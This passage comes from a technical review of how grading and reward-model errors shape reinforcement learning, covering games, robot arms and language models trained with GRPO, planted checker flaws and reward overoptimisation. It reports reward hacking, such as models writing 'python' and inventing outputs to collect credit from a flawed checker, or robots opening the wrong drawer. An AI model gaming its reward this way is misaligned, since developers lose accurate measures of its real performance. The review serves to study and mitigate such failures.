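| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

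Averaged over the games, BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% and ELLM- by 22%, but the original rewards were often worse than none. In Minigrid, BiMI with curiosity barely beat curiosity alone. The most convincing gain is in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination scored more than 50% higher than curiosity alone and agents picked up the key in the first room more often.

In Crafter, BiMI made both rewards worse, by 15% and 12%. Players have to drink, eat and sleep repeatedly, so the reward for an instruction such as drinking water should fire often. The frequency penalty doesn't distinguish false positives from genuine successes that happen often. One-time credit without the penalty helped slightly, but no version of either reward reached the score of an agent with no added reward.

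### When credit for unfinished work is harmless

Huang and colleagues say that their tasks may overstate the harm of false positives. They chose games with long sequences of steps and very rare rewards, where an agent misled by a false positive gets little true reward to correct its behavior. They also accept that rewarding partly correct behavior can sometimes help an agent explore.

*Potential-based shaping* is a case in which such credit provably leaves the goal unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and pay the agent $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, without changing which policy is best. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, these payments add up to

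$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The terms for all the states in between cancel out, so if $\Phi$ is zero wherever the game ends, the total depends only on the starting state. An agent that earns credit for standing near the key loses that credit when it falls off the cliff, plus enough to offset discounting. In the three games, the agent received vision-language rewards for reaching a state but lost nothing for leaving it.

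If a developer used a learned score as $\Phi$, the score's mistakes wouldn't change the best policy. But the agent would still need a true reward for finishing the task, because if the learned score were its only reward, its total reward would be the same whatever it did. Even with that true reward, the agent might not find the best policy quickly, as the agents that kept heading for the locked door showed.

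### Robots scored by vision-language models

Recent work on robots also finds that false positives do harm, but casts doubt on sparse, all-or-nothing rewards as a remedy. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score a video of a robot's attempt from 1, for no progress, to 5, for complete success. In simulated tasks, a learned progress score taught policies nearly as well as the true reward, while a learned yes/no success reward did significantly worse. However, these policies had already learned from demonstrations, so partial credit had less chance to lead them astray.

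They also found that policies performed better when trained on reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts, with a correlation of 0.83. They measured accuracy as the average distance between the predicted and true scores, which counts overrating and underrating equally. On a real robot arm, training with their larger model raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Training with a person's yes/no rewards raised success to 75% and 90%, respectively.

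The direction of the errors mattered more when another team used the smaller RoboReward model. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The system treated this as success, ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Training raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, and to 85% with the team's own model, also called Robometer. On a two-stage task, where a high score also moved the robot to the next stage, the success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer. The team was comparing a rival model with its own, and each figure comes from only 20 trials. The paper also reports that policies learned two to four times more efficiently from Robometer's continuous scores than from a reward given only for success.

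Robometer has the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that trained the RAM-inserting robots, used Robometer's reward to train a simulated robot to open a middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the upper drawer instead 10.9 points more often, up from 14.1%. When the simulator supplied the true reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures went from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and to 10.0% with the true reward. The robot still improved despite the false positives, so a developer watching only the success rate would have missed the problem.

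Luo and colleagues also worked out which false positives grow. Under light training, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original policy, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. At the start, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most attempts accomplished very little and scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common as they replaced these attempts.

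A second task, stacking a red cube that sat beside a decoy cube, tested the rule before training. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than correct stacks, at 0.67 against 0.55, and training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, correct stacks scored higher, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. A developer can run the same check by running the policy a few hundred times before training, labeling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. The check correctly predicted the result of training in all nine of the study's setups, although the researchers made two of those predictions after the training.

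Their repair removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the video frames again and scores those instead. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same changes as with the true reward. The method needs a simulator, but the resulting policies also made fewer wrong-drawer mistakes on the physical robot. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too and so lost their reward.

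The growth rule shows why such missed successes can matter. Suppose a reward credits half of all successes, 30% of wrong-drawer failures and nothing else. If each of these two outcomes makes up 10% of attempts, the average credit is 0.08, so training increases both. Once successes reach 70% and wrong-drawer failures 20%, the average is 0.41, and the wrong-drawer failures start to decline. But if the reward credited only 20% of successes, opening the wrong drawer would always earn more credit on average than opening the right one, so the missed successes would make the same false-positive rate harmful.

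## Random and repeatable errors when language models are graded

In the drawer experiments, an outcome became more common if it earned more credit than the attempts it replaced. GRPO makes a similar comparison when it updates a language model, but only among answers to the same question. The effect of a grading error therefore depends on the scores of the other answers to that question.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

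For each answer in a question's group, GRPO converts the score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

$\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers that each score 1 or 0.

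| Answers with credit | Advantage with credit | Advantage without credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

When the grader credits only one of eight answers to a hard question, training reinforces that answer as strongly as possible, whether or not it is correct. If all eight get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the question.

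### Errors that strike at random

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what GRPO does when the grader makes random mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong. A correct answer gets credit with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the average gap between them is Youden's index, $J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. For small updates, the share of wrong answers changes according to

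$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update, and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores when a share $p$ of answers is wrong. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of $J$. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero when $J$ is positive and has no tendency to rise or fall when $J$ is zero. When $J$ is negative, the grader favors wrong answers and their share rises toward one.

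The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is close to zero when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the policy learns fastest from questions of medium difficulty. If the policy never answers a question correctly, $p$ is 1 and stays there, because training can only change how often the policy gives answers it already produces.

Under this equation, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

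To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the pass/fail results at random, at fixed rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try.

| J | FPR | Share of correct programs rejected | Solved after training | Change (points) |
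|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the equation in every row, but the runs were too short to show that noisy and exact rewards lead to the same final accuracy. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

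In the two rows with $J=0.3$, false positives also did more damage than missed successes, as they did in the robot experiments. The equation gives a possible reason. Early in training, when most programs are wrong, a grader that credits 70% of wrong programs gives out a lot of credit almost at random. The scores vary more, so $\sigma(p)$ is larger and each update is less effective. Late in training, the same grader has the advantage. It never rejects a correct program, so when nearly all programs are correct, the few without credit are certainly wrong, and the update pushes strongly against them. A longer run might therefore have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

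### When one wrong answer always gets credit

The equation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to get credit. Rad and colleagues made this true in their experiment by flipping verdicts at random, so the policy could not earn more reward by favoring one kind of wrong answer. Real graders may credit some kinds of wrong answers much more often than others.

Here is a made-up illustration. Suppose a grader credits 90% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always credits wrong answers that follow one rare pattern. Before training, 30% of answers are correct, 69% are ordinary wrong answers and 1% follow the pattern. The overall FPR is

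$$\frac{0.69\times0.05+0.01\times1}{0.70}\approx 6.4\%$$

and $J$ is about 0.84, so the grader looks good. Now let each kind of answer grow according to how its average credit $r$ compares with the average for all answers, $\bar r$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(r-\bar r)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of answers of one kind, correct or not.

| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare pattern | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
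| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50% | about 0% | 50% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 17% | about 0% | 83% | −0.10 |

The share of correct answers peaks at about 93% near time 6.7, when $J$ reaches zero. By then, training has removed most of the ordinary wrong answers, so most of the remaining wrong answers follow the pattern and the FPR is 90%. Answers that follow the pattern earn 0.1 more credit on average than correct answers, so the ratio of pattern-following answers to correct ones grows by a factor of $e^{0.1t}$. They start out 30 times rarer than correct answers and become equally common at $t=\ln(30)/0.1\approx34$.

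The sign of $J$ at each moment still shows whether accuracy is rising or falling, but its starting value is a poor predictor of final accuracy. Time here is not measured in training steps. The formula is simpler than the one for GRPO, which changes the shares of rare patterns more slowly because a pattern with a 1% share would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight answers.

The pattern overtakes correct answers only because the grader fails to credit some of them. If it credited all of them, the pattern and correct answers would earn the same, and the final split would be about 97% correct answers and 3% pattern.

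### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced repeatable grading errors to study their effect on real models. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a close relative of GRPO that uses the same kind of normalised advantage. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers to each.

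In each run, the reward came from the exact checker with one flaw added. Some flaws occurred at random, and others depended on a feature of the answer. The table shows the share of 500 new questions answered correctly after training, as judged by the exact checker.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
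| Credits a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Credits wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Credits any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Credits any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. In a delayed run, accuracy rises more slowly than with the exact checker but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it falls, often to nearly zero.

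Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Repeatable false positives caused plateaus or collapse, and collapse occurred even without a high initial false positive rate. In contrast, crediting a random half of wrong answers, a false positive rate of 50% throughout training, lowered Qwen's score by only about three points.

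The plateau follows from the way GRPO normalises scores. In the run that credited near misses, the checker was crediting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. When every answer gets the same credit, every advantage is zero, so training does not push the policy to turn near misses into exact answers.

Some repeatable errors are hard to exploit. When the checker credited wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Training plateaued when the range was wide or close to the usual length of an answer, since the policy could then produce answers of that length more easily.

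### Why one word stalled training and another destroyed it

The policy learned a different way of answering for each trigger word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code for the sum and then invented the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above when the correct answer is 79.637.

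Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage answer $y_i$ would have if the exact checker had scored its group. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

For example, if two of four answers to a question are correct, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears only in the correct answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and a phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has 0. A negative value means that answers containing the phrase tend to be worse than the others.

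They then tested about 60 three-token phrases as triggers for OLMo. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers and got its own training run of up to 300 steps. Here are four of the phrases.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
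| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers caused plateaus. The model learned to write "add the first" or "to the result" while doing the sum, and it kept much of its accuracy. Of the two phrases associated with wrong answers, the more frequent one, "reason step by", caused a collapse. The model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain that phrase, instead of answering. The less frequent one, "let me verify", disappeared from the model's answers, and accuracy ended close to the level reached with the exact checker.

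The phrase disappeared even though it always earned credit, because correct answers always earned credit too. It had an advantage over the model's other answers only while many of those were wrong, and they were improving quickly. "Reason step by" was more than twice as common at the start, which probably let it spread before the model became good at arithmetic. The starting frequencies cover a narrow range, so the experiment doesn't show how common a phrase must be to take over in other tasks.

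The outcome also depends on the model. In a separate test, Egashira and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect. But crediting near misses, which only stalled the other two models, made this one collapse at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. It could probably already produce nearly correct answers, so it gained little from being rewarded for them.

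The main findings held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a much larger model, OLMo3-32B. But the experiments used one arithmetic task and grader flaws that the researchers chose, and real graders may have many flaws that depend on the question as well as the answer.

### A smaller flaw with a worse result

In the near-miss runs, the checker credited wrong answers on either side of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then had it credit only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This one-sided checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, so its FPR started lower, but accuracy ended lower than with the two-sided flaw, especially for OLMo.

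Suppose that the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model that is unsure of the exact figure does best by aiming for 100, the middle of the range. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the middle is 105, so training rewards the model for aiming too high. The researchers give a similar explanation, that the one-sided flaw pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who chose the checker with the lower starting false positive rate (FPR) would have picked the worse one.

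### Checking exactly some of the time

An exact check is often possible but too expensive to run on every answer. To test whether occasional use is enough, Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed checker and the exact one. In the runs that had stalled, using the exact checker in one step out of ten mostly fixed the problem, and accuracy rose with a delay. In the run that had collapsed, one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using the exact checker in every second step prevented it.

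In most cases, the model kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Because the checker then marked every answer correct, the training steps that used it had almost no effect, and the model learned from the steps that used the exact checker. Judged by the flawed checker's scores, the model would have seemed perfect throughout, so those scores were useless for measuring progress even where training had worked.

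### Persistent errors in real code tests

The planted flaws show what can happen, but not how often ordinary graders have such flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that nobody planted. Its reward came from unit tests, not a learned model, so it is a comparison case. The errors repeat because a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time.

The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which later added about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems with GRPO, in five pairs of 400-step runs. In each pair, one run rewarded the model for passing the original tests and the other rewarded it for passing the added ones. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data so that the results could not influence the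 choice of analysis.

Zhang first sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model to find the problems where wrong programs were accepted. On those problems, 45.9% of the programs that earned credit in training failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Bugs in the added tests caused some of these failures. After reviewing all 2,821 cases, Zhang judged that 47.57% of the programs were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The figure depends on detailed rules about what counts as wrong, and an earlier version of the rules gave 68.84%.

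The false credit raised the model's training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm to its ability. On 292 held-out problems, the solve rate of the models trained on the added tests was only 0.20 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points.

The false positives did not become more common either. They made up 14.5% of credited programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their share also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although the test for one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise.

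Training did reward wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with any credited programs, every credited program was a false positive, so the whole positive advantage went to programs that failed the added tests. Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach new ones. The untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different from one another.

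The errors were also specific to individual problems. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one problem usually fails the tests for the next, whereas "Certainly" earned credit on every question. Correct programs also nearly always earned credit, so the wrong ones had no lasting advantage over them. These differences probably explain much of the contrast with the arithmetic runs.

Zhang's result covers only small models, short problems and short training, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it discloses that language models wrote much of the code and text. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, saw undeserved credit grow during training with a weak grader and medical rubrics, where the same kind of loophole could presumably work on many questions.

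### Correct answers that earn nothing

A rule-based checker often rejects a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer, for example as an interval instead of an inequality. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that one widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. When the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, they found that the models had misjudged only one.

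This 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were wrong, which can be very different from the share of correct answers it rejected. In the earlier made-up table of 1,000 attempts, the learned reward rejected 10% of the successes, but only 10 of its 865 rejections, or 1.2%, were mistakes.

Under GRPO, these errors are most harmful on hard questions. If only one of the policy's eight answers is correct and the checker rejects it, the whole group scores zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, but the language models judged that only 35% had none. On the remaining 15%, the policy had solved the problem but learned nothing from it.

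Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every answer the checker rejects. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 questions where the checker was known to reject correct answers. Rechecking during training raised the models' average scores on four maths benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain came from a benchmark they had built from answers that are hard to check, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points. Rechecking added about 6% overhead to training.

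Rechecking only the answers that a first checker rejected can recover missed successes or create new false positives, but it can't remove false positives that the first checker accepted.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, she can try to undo the errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a formula for this. Let $\tilde R$ be the grader's verdict, 1 or 0, let $\rho_0$ be the FPR, and let $\rho_1$ be the share of correct answers that get no credit. The corrected reward is

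$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

The denominator is Youden's index. With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, an answer that receives credit gets a reward of 1.29, and one that doesn't gets −0.14. A correct answer receives credit 80% of the time, so its average reward is 1, and a wrong answer's average is 0, the same as a perfect grader would give.

This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every score and divides every score by another, and normalising the advantages cancels both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and pass the corrected values directly to the update.

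They also offer a version that needs only $\rho_1$, which is often easier to estimate. It weights credited answers by $\rho_1$ and uncredited answers by $\rho_1-1$, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so the update still points, on average, in the same direction as with a perfect grader. To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV.

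On six maths benchmarks, this second version beat uncorrected training with a rule-based checker by an average of 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Training with TinyV's second look but without the correction did worse than training with the checker alone for three of the four models, which conflicts with the gains Xu and colleagues reported. This may be because Cai and colleagues used a dataset that Xu and colleagues describe as easy to check, which probably left TinyV fewer correct answers to recover and made its own mistakes matter more.

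The formulas assume error rates that don't depend on the answer. Cai and colleagues tried a case where the rate of missed successes depended on the answer's format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without a correction lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, the false-positive rate was 20% for every format, so the test did not cover graders that credit some kinds of wrong answer more often than others.

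The made-up example with the rare pattern shows why such answers are a problem. With the starting error rates, the formula gives an average of 1 to correct answers, slightly below 0 to ordinary wrong answers, and 1.12 to the rare pattern, so the pattern still earns the most. The correction uses only the grader's verdict, so it treats undeserved and deserved credit the same way.

### What decides whether an error grows

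Egashira and colleagues also varied how often the trigger earned credit. When "python" earned credit 100% of the time, both models collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with the exact checker.

Correct answers always earned credit in these runs, so a trigger that earned credit half the time was a poor substitute for getting the sum right, while one that always earned credit was as good as a correct answer and much easier to produce. It is therefore most important to compare the credit for a particular kind of wrong answer with the credit for a correct one, and how easily the policy can produce each. Overall error rates don't show this because they average over all wrong answers, so they mostly reflect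 the common ones.

The harm an exploit does also depends on more than how far it spreads. "Certainly" spread through the model's answers, but those answers could still include correct arithmetic, and occasional exact checks were enough to restore accuracy. "Python" replaced the arithmetic, so the same flaw in the checker did far more damage.

A developer can estimate some of this before training by sampling the policy's answers, grouping the wrong ones by kind, and comparing the credit each kind gets with the credit correct answers get. The main difficulty is that the sample may miss rare errors. A sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including an error pattern that makes up 1% of answers, but only a 26% chance of including one that makes up 0.1%. The rarer pattern could still become more common during training if it gets more credit than a correct answer.

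## What happens as the agent is optimised harder against the score

A reward model's scores are continuous, so even a small error can raise an answer's score. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, some of which score highly partly because the reward model overrated them.

Suppose the score is an answer's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2, because the true value and the error vary equally and each accounts for half of the score on average. More generally, if the true value $v$ has variance $\sigma_v^2$ and the error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, an answer with score $s$ has an expected true value of

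$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]=s\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If the error's standard deviation were 2, the same answer would have an expected true value of 0.8.

This selection effect makes a policy look better than it is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. An answer that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The effect can't by itself cause *overoptimisation*, in which the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

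A rare loophole can. Suppose one answer in 10,000, whatever its true value, has a feature that adds 10 to its score.

| Score of the chosen answer | Chance that it uses the loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 0% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.5% | 2.9 |
| 7 | 69% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 99.7% | −1.0 |
| 10 | about 100% | 0.0 |
| 16 | about 100% | 3.0 |

Up to a score of about 6, the loophole is too rare to matter much. But ordinary answers almost never score 8, so nearly every answer that does has used the loophole. Without the loophole's extra 10 points, such an answer would have scored −2, which implies a true value of about −1.

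### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this pattern in language models. They wanted to know how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the *gold* reward.

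A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained reward models smaller than the gold model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised the policy against one of these reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest, so the policy doesn't change.

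One test question was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the small model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher but which had a gold score of −0.34. With $n=30{,}000$, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this answer above "A sponge", so it is imperfect too. Results for single questions jump around like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

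To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$, and the logarithm is natural. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If 1% of the original policy's answers are poems and the new policy writes only poems, with the same mix of poems as before, the divergence is $\log 100\approx4.6$. If the new policy writes poems half the time, the divergence is about 1.6. For best-of-n, the researchers used the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

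"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" defines $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and fits a simple curve in $d$ to the gold reward for each method. The gold reward is measured as the gain over the original policy's average score, in standard deviations of the gold score. The position and height of each peak can be calculated from the fitted curve.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
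|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more would make the chosen answers worse on average, although the small reward model's scores would keep rising.

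Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it on data up to $n=60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite.

They explain the two constants with different kinds of error. The selection effect makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the learned reward. They attribute most of $\beta$, and so the eventual decline, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

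Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Reinforcement learning can change the policy in many ways that don't affect the reward, and those changes also add to the divergence. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The methods looked more alike when compared by the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

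### Larger reward models and more data

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for all sizes of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew. Small changes in $\beta$ matter a lot because it appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's location. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=7.4$ and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 2.46.

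More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold reward, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The formula also suggests how much a developer gains by replacing the reward model during training, as in the Atari experiments. Suppose she uses $k$ reward models in turn, each for an equal part of the distance $d$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. Going from one reward model to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The extra models don't reduce the selection effect, which would remain even if every model were newly trained.

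Later work has largely confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used in place of the true reward, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did, and a correction for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

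Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and tells the policy nothing about the rest. The best it can do is pick the best answer it has information about, and the largest of $N$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. The KL divergence sets a second limit, because picking the best of $n$ answers uses up about $\log n$. Together, these limits cap the gain $\Delta$ over the original policy at

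$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the second limit is about 6.4, so a larger $K$ could not raise the cap. The bound levels off there but does not predict the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The test of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, and much better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

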